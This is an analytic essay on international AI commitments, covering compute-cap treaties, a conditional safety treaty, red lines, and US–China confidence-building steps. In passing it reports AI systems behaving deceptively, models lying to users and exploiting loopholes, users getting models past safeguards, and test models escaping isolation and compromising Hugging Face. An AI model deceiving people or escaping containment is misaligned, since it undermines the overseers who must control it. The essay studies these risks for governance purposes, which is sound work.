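# Which commitments on AI countries should make, and which are worth pushing for

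## What countries can promise about AI, and what "net positive" means

A commitment on artificial intelligence (AI) is a government's public promise about what it will build, permit, forbid, report or share. Governments began making many of these commitments in late 2023. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), China announced a Global AI Governance Initiative that October, the G7 issued principles for developers of advanced AI soon after, and 28 nations at the first AI Safety Summit, held in Britain in November, agreed to commission a report on the state of the science.

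By September 2026, the UN General Assembly was divided over international commitments on AI. The president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched a call for control of the most advanced AI, backed by leaders of more than 20 countries. A day later, US President Donald Trump told the Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology, according to Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address* (2026). Neither the United States nor China signed the call. People who disagree about such commitments often confuse whether a commitment would leave the world better off with whether anyone should spend effort trying to secure it.

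### Terms and risks

A frontier developer is a company or state body that trains the most capable AI models. In training, the developer repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model performs well on large amounts of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Rule-makers often use it as a rough measure of capability because a developer can estimate it before the model exists. *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit*, which the Centre for Future Generations produced just after the British summit, proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. It argued that nobody knew what models above the threshold could do or how safe they were, and it advised raising the threshold once such models proved safe. This kind of threshold marks the limit of what is known about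 models rather than measuring how dangerous they are.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Trump announced in the same speech that US government documents would say "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence", so American documents and agreements on "SI" after September 2026 may have nothing to do with superintelligence.

People who ask governments for commitments on AI worry about four dangers. The first is misuse. The Carnegie Endowment's survey of policymakers' concerns includes easier access to biological and nuclear weapons and weaker cybersecurity. The second is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their makers' interests and people can no longer stop them. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* points out that some advanced systems have already behaved deceptively while developers give them more autonomy. Borenstein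 reported in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (2026) that a UN scientific panel warned of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm. The third is war, through sharper rivalry or AI that undermines nuclear deterrence. The fourth is concentration of power. In Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), a list of governance projects, Lukas Finnveden observes that a leader who attempts a coup today depends on subordinates who may refuse, whereas developers could train AI systems to obey without question.

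### The form of a promise

A leader's statement is the easiest commitment to make. One example is the Finnish and Norwegian text *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. They also want UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification (checking that other countries are keeping their word) and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Much of this is for others to do, and agreeing to "explore" an institution commits countries to little, so a head of government could endorse the call, change very little at home, and still claim to have honored it.

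A political declaration is a joint text that several governments sign without taking on legal duties. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, give the example of Pax Silica, a US-led declaration of December 2025 on secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Pax Silica had 24 signatories after its second summit in June 2026. The Carnegie Endowment predicted in 2024 that states would start with such declarations because treaties on many AI issues would be out of reach in the short and medium term.

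A bilateral understanding needs only two governments, and they don't always need a common text. When the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue and open a channel for AI incidents, each published its own wording, one using "SI" and the other "AI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Such understandings can lapse when the people who made them leave office. An earlier intergovernmental channel, opened in Geneva in May 2024, did not survive the change of US administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

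National law is different because it binds companies. Companies that break the European Union's AI Act can be fined. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, also bind companies, though the Carnegie Endowment attributes them more to a desire to control information than to protect individual rights. But a law only weakly binds the government that passed it. Chinese policymakers soon relaxed some of their rules because they feared stifling industry, and in the summer of 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, as Tanner and colleagues note.

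Treaties have so far been the emptiest form of commitment on AI, though they look like the firmest. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU in May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council of Europe members.

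The legal form of a promise is a poor guide to how far it binds. A state that has signed but not ratified a treaty must still refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, as Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explains. The same article discusses the lawyer Mujib Jimoh's term "expressive hard law", meaning that the text has the form of binding law but for now works mainly as a signal, and governments get credit for signing without having to change much at home.

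### Content and conditions

What a government promises matters more. For this purpose commitments fall into five kinds:

- **Prohibit.** The government rules something out altogether. The EU's AI Act bans social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Campaigners call an agreed prohibition of this sort a red line.
- **Cap.** The activity stays legal up to a ceiling. The example here is a proposal and not yet anyone's promise: Finnveden's suggestion that the world never let growth or innovation run faster than about five times its 2023 pace.
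- **Disclose.** Under an executive order of June 2026, US developers may voluntarily give the federal government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order rules out mandatory licensing. Tanner and colleagues add that it gives no evaluative purpose for the 30 days beyond deciding whether the model falls under the order.
- **Communicate.** The US–China incident channel belongs here, as do other confidence-building measures, modest steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other.
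- **Share.** In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Chinese officials present as a platform for cooperation on innovation.

*International AI Institutions*, a literature review of 49 proposals for new international bodies, uses a different classification with seven models. Three match the kinds above fairly well: enforcing standards or restrictions, stabilisation and emergency response, and distributing benefits or access. The other four (scientific consensus, political consensus, policy coordination and joint research) mostly concern how states reach agreement and work together, rather than what each state commits to do.

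Any of these promises can be unconditional or conditional. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed, without conditions, the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. The Council of Europe convention binds the countries that ratify it only once enough of them have done so. Conditions can also be technical. Finnveden thinks good proposals should probably specify what states will do once AI reaches certain measured levels of capability. A conditional promise requires little of a country until it matters, and no country has to move alone, but governments can argue about whether the condition has been met.

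### Net positive compared with what?

A commitment is net positive if it leaves the world better off in expectation than it would be without the commitment, counting how other countries and companies respond. The world without the commitment may differ from the present. A promise to do what a government was going to do anyway therefore has almost no net benefit. The EU's ratification of the convention is close to such a promise where private companies are concerned. The EU formally declared that it would apply the convention to them by implementing the AI Act, which it had adopted in June 2024, before the convention opened for signature. Ratification may make that law a little harder to weaken, and it counts towards the five ratifications the convention needs to take effect, but it hardly changes what European companies must do.

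A good promise can become harmful because of how other countries respond. Suppose countries A and B are each about to train a dangerous new model, and A is the more careful of the two. To use invented figures, say the chance of a disaster is 10 per cent if neither promises anything. If both delay for six months of testing, it falls by six points, to 4 per cent. If only A delays, B finishes first with less testing, some of A's engineers and customers move to B, and the chance rises by two points, to 12 per cent. If p is the probability that B follows A, then A's promise lowers the risk on average by 6p − 2(1 − p) points, so it helps only if p is greater than one in four.

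Much of the disagreement over restraint is about those inputs. If A's lone restraint raised the risk to 16 per cent instead of 12, the promise would be worth making only if B were more likely than not to follow. p is also not fixed, since B may be racing partly because it expects A to race.

Some promises do good even if only one country keeps them. A country that keeps a human in charge of its nuclear weapons makes an accidental launch less likely whatever its rival does, and a published report of a serious AI failure helps developers everywhere avoid repeating it. Prohibitions and caps on development are the most likely to cause problems if only one country keeps them. Another drawback to weigh is that enforcing them may require close monitoring, which gives the monitors power they could abuse.

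### Worth pushing for

"Net positive" describes the promise itself, but whether a promise is worth pushing for also depends on the advocate. The promise must be net positive, and advocacy must be likely enough to change the outcome that the effort wouldn't be better used elsewhere. A promise can easily meet the first condition and fail the second. Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, the organisers gathered over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Promises of help with skills and infrastructure may well do good, but governments seem inclined to make them without being asked, so one more campaigner would probably add little. A worldwide ban on superintelligence has the opposite problem, because its benefit could be enormous but the US president opposes international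 control of any kind.

Finnveden's list can be used to screen possible norms, or shared expectations of how states and companies will behave, before anyone campaigns for them. For each one, he would work out the details and then ask how plausible it is that a credible norm could form, whether it would be good or bad, and whether partial movement towards it would be good or bad. He asks about partial movement to avoid proposing norms that backfire when they win less than complete support.

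His own candidates fare quite differently on that question. One would forbid a "first strike" intelligence explosion, meaning that no company or country may unilaterally start a runaway process in which AI accelerates the improvement of AI. A nation could begin only if somebody else already had, or if a majority of other nations agreed. The norm would be hard to make credible, since Finnveden regards the problem of verifying a joint slowdown as wide open. Yet its exception protects those who keep it, because they are free to respond if a rival breaks it. (A false alarm would free everyone at once, which is a serious weakness.)

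The cap on growth has no such exception. Countries that honoured it would fall behind those that did not, so partial support could leave the least cooperative countries in control of the future. Finnveden's "dubiously enforceable promises" work better when only some countries make them. He imagines the US Congress passing a bill that promises other nations, among other things, not to use powerful AI to violate their sovereignty. He thinks the bill would have some value even though nobody could enforce it, because it would make the promised conduct more likely. That value does not depend on a second country passing the same bill.

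For an advocate, the most important question is whether partial movement helps, because advocacy usually produces only partial movement. Even a successful campaign tends to win only some of the governments it wanted, a softer text, or signatures without ratifications. The September call won over more than 20 countries but not the United States or China, which matter most. According to the UN panel's figures, as reported by Tanner and colleagues, roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers is in the United States and 15 per cent is in China. Falling short of the full goal is no disaster if partial movement is still an improvement, but if it leaves things worse, a campaign can succeed by every ordinary measure and do harm. Sometimes better drafting is enough to turn partial movement from a harm into an improvement, for instance by suspending a cap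 until named rivals accept it.

### Five views

People disagree about which danger is greatest and how rivals would respond to restraint. Some want to stop or limit the most advanced AI by treaty. Others look for practical cooperation that can exist alongside competition, as Xiao (2026) does in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Trump says the United States will encourage the technology, "not rein it in" (quoted in Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*). The table gives each view in its simplest form, though many people hold more than one.

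| View | Commitment it favours | Chief worry |
|---|---|---|
| Halt or cap the most advanced AI | A treaty that bans superintelligence or limits training compute | Loss of control |
| Small first steps between rivals | Incident channels, regular talks and other confidence-building measures | Misreading that leads to war |
| Bind one's own developers | National laws that require testing and incident reports | Companies that release unsafe models |
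| No binding limits | Voluntary cooperation with developers, and a refusal of international control | Losing the lead to a rival |
| Share access, benefits and power | Promises of access to AI, a share of the gains and a say in decisions | Exclusion and concentrated power |

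## Treaties to halt or cap the most advanced AI

People who want a treaty to restrain the most advanced AI mostly agree about the danger, but they disagree about when to stop development. Some would stop it now, before anyone knows whether the next model will be dangerous. Others would let it continue under inspection until inspectors find an unacceptable risk.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, argue for stopping now in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Training sets a model's internal numbers automatically, and they say nobody can adjust those numbers by hand to give the model a particular goal. They think that on the current path someone will build a superintelligence before anyone solves alignment, the problem of making AI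 systems pursue the goals people intend. As evidence, they cite failures at easier problems: users can still persuade models to ignore their safeguards, and models exploit loopholes and lie to users despite developers' efforts to prevent this. People can correct such faults in today's models, but a superintelligence with the wrong goals might leave nobody able to correct anything.

Waiting for clearer evidence is risky because developers learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* compares the situation to that of a driver in fog who should brake because they know there is a cliff ahead but have almost no idea how far away it is.

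Scher and colleagues also cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI comes to outperform people at every task. They argue, surely rightly, that no other industry could run such a risk. But whether a treaty is net positive depends on how much of the danger it would remove, and on its drawbacks.

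No country can do much of this alone. The same paper estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The paper therefore calls for a worldwide halt, with those two countries in charge.

### Calls for a prohibition

Many people support a prohibition. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The signatories include Prince Harry, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence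 Ban*, 2025). The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, reported five Nobel laureates among the signatories and more than 50,000 signatures in its newsletter. The Future of Life Institute's website has since shown 134,015 signatures.

The Statement attracted such a mixture of people partly because it leaves so much open. It doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus, how to measure public support, or which government should move first, so people who would disagree about any actual treaty can all sign it. Their signatures are good evidence that the goal is popular, but not that any particular treaty would be.

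US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI.

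Sanders's office justified the bill by pointing to recent failures to control AI, which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* lists. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI disclosed that models being tested had broken out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

The bill differs from the Statement in two ways. Its ban has no end, whereas the Statement names conditions for lifting one. Its pause would also begin in the United States without waiting for China or for any international agreement. The sponsors do want other countries to follow, and their press release, in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* (2026), promises a policy of international agreements and export controls. If a pause by the United States alone gains only about six months, the bill's effect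 on the risk depends almost entirely on how China responds.

### A draft for halting now

Scher and colleagues published their fifteen-article draft agreement in November 2025 as an example of what a worldwide halt would require. They present its numbers as best guesses for negotiators to revise.

The United States and China would lead a coalition that any country could join. They would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would act only when all its members agree. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, review training runs and propose new limits, and either government could veto its decisions. In MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the two powers would reach this arrangement in stages. They would first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then give advance notice of large training runs, and finally accept limits that each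 side can check.

The draft's central provision is a cap on training compute. A separate limit covers post-training, the further training developers give a model after its main run.

| Amount of training | Rule in the draft agreement |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The developer reports its code and data beforehand, uses only methods on an approved list, and needs written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
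| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving vehicles |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP, including on older models | Prohibited |

This ceiling is far below the frontier. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was the first to use more than 10^25 FLOP, and MIRI estimates that about 30 models had passed that level as of 2025. Some models that were never the largest of their time also exceed the ceiling, including the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 (3 × 10^24 FLOP) and R1 (about 4 × 10^24), and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). A training run at the ceiling would cost around a million dollars.

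Although the training limit would catch all these models, people could keep using them and could modify them within the post-training limit. They just couldn't train another one like them. The proposal sets the limit so low because no one knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and because training was expected to become more efficient before any agreement took effect. The proposal also notes that arms control has cut below existing levels before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 forced the naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships.

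To enforce a ceiling on training, governments need to know where the chips are. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would have to find every cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and move it into a declared facility open to inspectors. Owners would keep their chips and could run existing models on them.

The limit is set at 16 H100s because of how long training would take on them. At a realistic rate of use, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A group that stayed below the limit could therefore train a small model quickly but would need years to train a prohibited one. The coalition would also monitor the making and sale of new chips. Inspectors would have one advantage in detecting cheating, because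 a handful of companies dominate the supply chain and a single Dutch firm, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips.

Limits on research are the most contentious part of the draft. Better methods could make AI more capable even if compute were capped, so the draft restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, research on training with scattered chips, and the design of better AI chips. Countries would have to stop their people from funding, publishing or even teaching work in the banned categories. Research on particular applications, such as diagnosis or drug discovery, would still be allowed. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but see no way around it.

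Countries outside the agreement would get no AI chips or chipmaking equipment. Their companies could still rent computing power inside the coalition, under monitoring, unless members banned that too. MIRI's policy team would add import bans on AI services from non-members, along with rewards for joining: access to the coalition's computing power, technical help for poorer countries, and an arrangement for richer countries to pay part of the monitoring costs. Chips wear out and become obsolete, so a country that stayed outside would slowly lose its stock. If it tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions, then sabotage the project, and as a last resort attack its data centres.

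The halt would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which the authors think could take decades. They suggest several conditions for lifting it, though they leave the details open:

- Alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving the problems they set themselves.
- Experts agree that the methods for aligning a superintelligence work.
- Governments have strong controls against misuse and proliferation.
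- A single, globally monitored project is ready to proceed with caution.

World leaders might add conditions on unemployment or concentrated power. A country could also leave on its own with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. It could still be attacked if it then pursued superintelligence.

### A halt that waits for a trigger

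The case for waiting is partly political and partly about cost. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), two of whom work at the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, suspect in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that people may act only on evidence of concrete harm. They propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which countries would accept inspections now and agree to halt only if inspectors find something dangerous enough. The treaty would get inspectors into laboratories before any crisis, as governments that fear the danger want, and governments that doubt it could still sign because they would expect never to have to halt.

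Like the MIRI draft, the treaty would need both the United States and China. It would cover civilian and military models and would work in three steps.

The proposal would use a compute threshold to decide which models need oversight, but it gives no number. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test models, would choose and revise the threshold, and could add other measures to it. The international proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set their first threshold anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, while the EU's AI Act uses 10^25 and President Biden's 2023 executive order used 10^26. The treaty proposals set low thresholds because their drafters think danger may begin sooner. As a result, and contrary to what one might expect, heavy duties would often apply to more models than mild duties such as reporting.

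The institutes would then test each model above the threshold at intervals during its training, with access to its inner workings as well as its answers. Accredited private auditors would check whether the developer protects its models from theft and whether its staff take safety seriously. The institutes could also require a safety case, a structured argument in which the developer explains what could go wrong and shows that it has kept the risk below a set level.

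As a last step, if the institutes decide that a model poses an unacceptable risk from misuse, malfunction or loss of control, the country concerned must make sure the model's development pauses.

The weak point is that Scholefield and colleagues give two different standards of proof for the institutes' decision. They write that the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which means the developer has to show that it is safe. But they also write that a pause follows if the institutes determine that the model does pose such a risk, which means the institutes have to show that it is dangerous. Testing a new kind of model will usually leave the institutes worried but unsure, and the treaty would need a rule for that case.

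Tests can't yet establish whether an AI system is safe or dangerous. The UK's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues report the researcher Luca Righetti's view that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably harmless in that respect, but one that passes may still be no use to a would-be attacker. He would rather design tests that settle the question, such as a controlled trial of whether novices could make a biological weapon with a model's help.

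Security clearances may limit an institute to closely examining only the models developed in its own country. An American institute would then decide whether to stop an American company, and China would have to accept its decision. A government that feared losing the race could pressure its own examiners, and the treaty would then fail without any country openly breaking it. China also had no official national institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, although five Chinese organisations shared similar functions.

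Scher and colleagues give another reason not to wait. Once a dangerous model exists, governments must control how people use it as well as stop the next training run. Tests during training reduce this problem but don't remove it, since a model may already be dangerous when a test first reveals it. Their own institute, MIRI, has nevertheless moved partly towards the conditional view. In its research agenda, MIRI's policy team favours first building an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI everywhere, and using it for a coordinated halt later. Both approaches require much the same things: knowledge of where chips are, trusted inspectors and a legal power to stop a training run. An advocate who can't choose between the two could work on these requirements and leave the timing open.

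### Red lines, and how to draw them

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN in September 2025, takes a third approach. It asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do, but with less than a month left, they have not done so.

The call leaves the choice of red lines to governments, but its organisers offer examples. Some concern how people use AI: giving it command of nuclear weapons, letting weapons kill without human control, mass surveillance and social scoring, and passing AI off as human. Others concern what AI systems can do, and would prohibit the uncontrolled release of systems that can disrupt critical infrastructure by cyberattack, systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction, systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation, and systems that people cannot shut down at once after losing control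 of them.

These red lines are attractive because hardly anyone would defend crossing them, but they would be hard to enforce. For a red line to work, outsiders must be able to tell whether a developer has crossed it, preferably before any harm occurs. The rule on nuclear command is clear enough, but the systems it governs are among the most secret in the world. The rule on self-improvement covers work that inspectors might be able to see, but it is unclear what it prohibits. Inspectors might find many AI systems writing code and running experiments at a laboratory, and would then have to argue about when such help becomes significant improvement "without authorisation", given that some manager authorised the whole programme.

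The reach of the Sanders–Casar bill depends on how it defines superintelligence, and two accounts of the bill differ. The sponsors' press release describes a system that exceeds human performance across most domains, or one that could destroy or disempower humanity. According to MeriTalk, a summary of the bill also covers systems that merely match human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could make a fair case that the summary's wording covers models already on sale, but that would be harder to argue from the press release's wording. Developers would want to know which definition applies, because the bill carries prison terms of up to 20 years.

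Arms control negotiators have usually handled this problem by setting numerical limits. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons, which avoided any debate about what counted as a big bomb. Scher and colleagues follow that example. Their draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, but inspectors could not wait to observe that. Under the draft, anyone who trains AI above the compute limits without permission is therefore presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors only have to count the operations used in training.

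A compute limit sacrifices some accuracy, because it will stop some harmless large models and miss a dangerous small one. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but accept compute as a stand-in. Most of the red lines on behaviour could make the same compromise. A ban on self-replicating AI would be much easier to enforce if it named a test, a pass mark, the body that runs the test, and the stage of training at which a developer must submit to it. Without those details, governments could sign the ban and then interpret it much as they liked, as they can with leaders' statements.

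### Objections and replies

Some people who favour an internationally controlled slowdown over a complete halt object that a halt has no good exit plan. A halt of several decades would have to survive new leaders, new rivals and the temptation to leave, and some of these critics say that such regimes often break down in their war games. They would rather use whatever cooperation they can get to move forward in careful steps. Defenders of a halt answer that the governing body can raise the cap once researchers have good evidence of safety, and that by then people will know far better than anyone does today what that evidence should be. Scher and colleagues add that they designed for a long halt because leaders can always end one early.

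That answers the objection that the halt has no way to end, but not the worry about who decides when it ends. Either the United States or China could veto a higher ceiling. If the evidence satisfied only one government, the halt would continue, and that government would have a growing reason to withdraw. A better draft would specify in advance which results would raise the ceiling, and to what figure, for at least the first increase.

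A halt might also hold back the alignment research that is meant to allow it to end. More capable models could help with that research, both as assistants and as objects of study, and critics want to keep increasing capability up to the most powerful systems that people can reliably control. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems of human-level ability may not be able to solve alignment quickly, and may not be trustworthy enough to use for the work. They fear that systems capable of doing the hard parts will already be dangerous.

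Neither side can show that it is right, because nobody has yet built the systems in question. But the draft narrows the disagreement by letting the technical body approve larger runs for safety evaluations and other work it judges safe. A team that could show it needed more computing might therefore get it, though that would depend largely on how freely the body gave permission. A treaty that guaranteed safety researchers a fixed share of the monitored chips would answer much of this objection without raising the limit for anyone else.

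Another concern is how much power the draft gives its enforcers. Officials could interview AI researchers and track where they work, auditors could be based inside some organisations, and the United States and China would decide who may train a large model. Other countries could propose amendments, but the Executive Council could ignore them and adopt its own without those countries' consent, so a state that joined would be accepting whatever rules the United States and China later agreed on.

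Scher and colleagues concede that an authoritarian government could abuse parts of the system. They argue that the present course is worse, because a private company would probably build the first superintelligence and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. This is a serious argument, but it works only if those people can control what they build. It will therefore be most persuasive to readers who think alignment may succeed, who have the least reason to want a halt. For other readers, the case depends more on the safeguards against abuse, and those that Scher and colleagues suggest (shared control, narrow powers, openness) are still general. Admitting more countries to the Executive Council would spread the power, but each new member would also have a veto.

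The most serious objection is that enforcement could lead to war. The draft permits members to attack data centres, and the cited precedents are the sabotage of Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. The defence is that states that came to fear superintelligence would use force with or without a treaty, and that an agreement at least gives them inspections and sanctions to try first. The draft also requires an attacker to explain itself publicly, limit the harm to civilians, take no territory and stop when the threat ends. Members promise not to retaliate against an attack that meets these rules.

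A country outside the agreement has made no such promise, and might have nuclear weapons. The review of each attack is weak too. The Executive Council would judge whether the action was necessary and proportionate, but because it acts by consensus, the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. Scher and colleagues at MIRI point to North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world deals with countries that seek forbidden technology. North Korea is an odd choice, because it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, endured the sanctions and got the bomb, while Scher and colleagues insist that a superintelligence must not be built even once. By that standard, the nuclear record shows how hard enforcement will be, though it also suggests that a treaty can keep the number of offenders small.

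Finally, more efficient training could make any fixed threshold ineffective. According to research that MIRI cites, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year, and newer data suggest a faster decline. At a factor of three, a run at the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP could match the DeepSeek-V3 of 2025 after one year. After six years, it would be equivalent to a run 729 times as large at the start, while the largest runs of 2025, at an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, were 500 times the ceiling. The limit on unmonitored chips would have to shrink at the same pace, from 16 H100s to fewer than two after two years and less than one after three.

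This is why the draft restricts research as well as compute. It also allows the head of the technical body to lower the thresholds immediately for thirty days if delay would be dangerous. This is a reasonable reply, but it makes the whole treaty depend on the research limits, which are the hardest to police because a new training method may need only a few people and ordinary computers. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty has no research limits, so its thresholds would have to keep falling, and each reduction would bring more developers, including smaller ones, under inspection. Scholefield and colleagues cite a proposal to revise thresholds as often as every couple of months.

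The MIRI draft places few restrictions on the use of existing models because it judged, in August 2025, that they were not obviously able to do much to advance AI research. Models now do a growing share of that research, so a halt that began today would probably have to restrict what people may do with models already in service. The draft says such restrictions would require more invasive measures.

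### What people would give up

Under the MIRI draft, people could keep using existing AI models, and specialised systems for medicine, driving or industry could continue to improve. They would lose access to any general model more capable than today's, possibly for decades, and to whatever such models might have contributed to science, health and incomes. This loss would grow with every year of the halt and would fall hardest on people who could not wait, such as patients with diseases that better AI might have helped to cure. Scher and colleagues also accept that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections could leak secrets, and that industry and financial markets would suffer. MIRI's note on thresholds acknowledges that a ceiling set too low would waste a huge amount of value. But the same models might have killed everyone, and how a reader weighs that risk against the losses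 depends mostly on how likely it seems.

The conditional treaty would be much less burdensome than a halt at first. Developers above the threshold would pay for audits and better security, and might have to wait weeks or months for the institutes, but their new models would still reach the public. If a pause came, it would be as burdensome as a halt while it lasted, but people would have some evidence that it was necessary. A less obvious risk of the treaty is that the tests might miss something.

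Red lines vary widely in how much the public would lose by adopting them. It would lose almost nothing if AI were kept out of nuclear command. It could lose nearly as much from a strict ban on systems that can significantly improve themselves as from the MIRI draft, because developers increasingly use AI to build the next generation of AI, and forbidding that would slow the whole field.

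## Small first steps between rivals

Many people who work on US–China relations want the two governments to start with smaller commitments than a treaty to halt or cap AI, choosing ones that help a country even if its rival does not reciprocate. They suggest keeping humans in control of nuclear and other major military decisions, setting up a channel for discussing AI incidents, giving advance notice of activities that a rival could misread, and working together on a few safety problems.

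In the invented example of countries A and B, A's delay helped only if B was likely enough to follow. Suppose instead that each country that keeps a person in charge of its nuclear launches cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point. If A does this, the chance falls by one point even if B does not, and by two if B does too. The commitment is attractive because A benefits without having to predict what B will do.

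Rivals can take some first steps without inspecting each other. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), states are unlikely to agree on limits to AI in nuclear forces, because compliance would be hard to verify even with highly intrusive inspections. But each state can reduce the risks of its own systems by confining AI to uses where little is at stake, people have time to review the results, and operators can isolate a failure.

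The other candidates don't pass the test so easily. In a conventional war, a force that waits for a person to decide may lose to one that doesn't. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told the US broadcaster VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to decide and act faster than its adversaries. An incident channel needs two willing parties, though the domestic reporting that supports it is useful without a partner. Rivals' interests differ even on nuclear weapons. A government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike has a reason to automate retaliation. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former US officials discuss why Russia might need an automated chain of command when the United States does not.

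### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The first commitment followed five years of preparation by scholars and former officials in unofficial talks run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, as Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* recounts. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's words, and the Chinese government's summary made the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

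The Lima promise covers only the final decision. AI could still interpret radar data, choose targets or recommend a launch. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) warns that current systems could speed up a crisis and overwhelm leaders with information. A president who had only a few minutes to approve an AI's recommendation would still be keeping the promise.

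The next step took almost two years. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China announced that the two governments would hold an AI dialogue. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that talks on a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors would probably start within four to eight weeks (Karson and Koh, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*). Four months later, on 20 September, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng agreed on a dialogue with an "incident line", and Bessent said the next day that they next wanted to start discussing protocols (*US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*).

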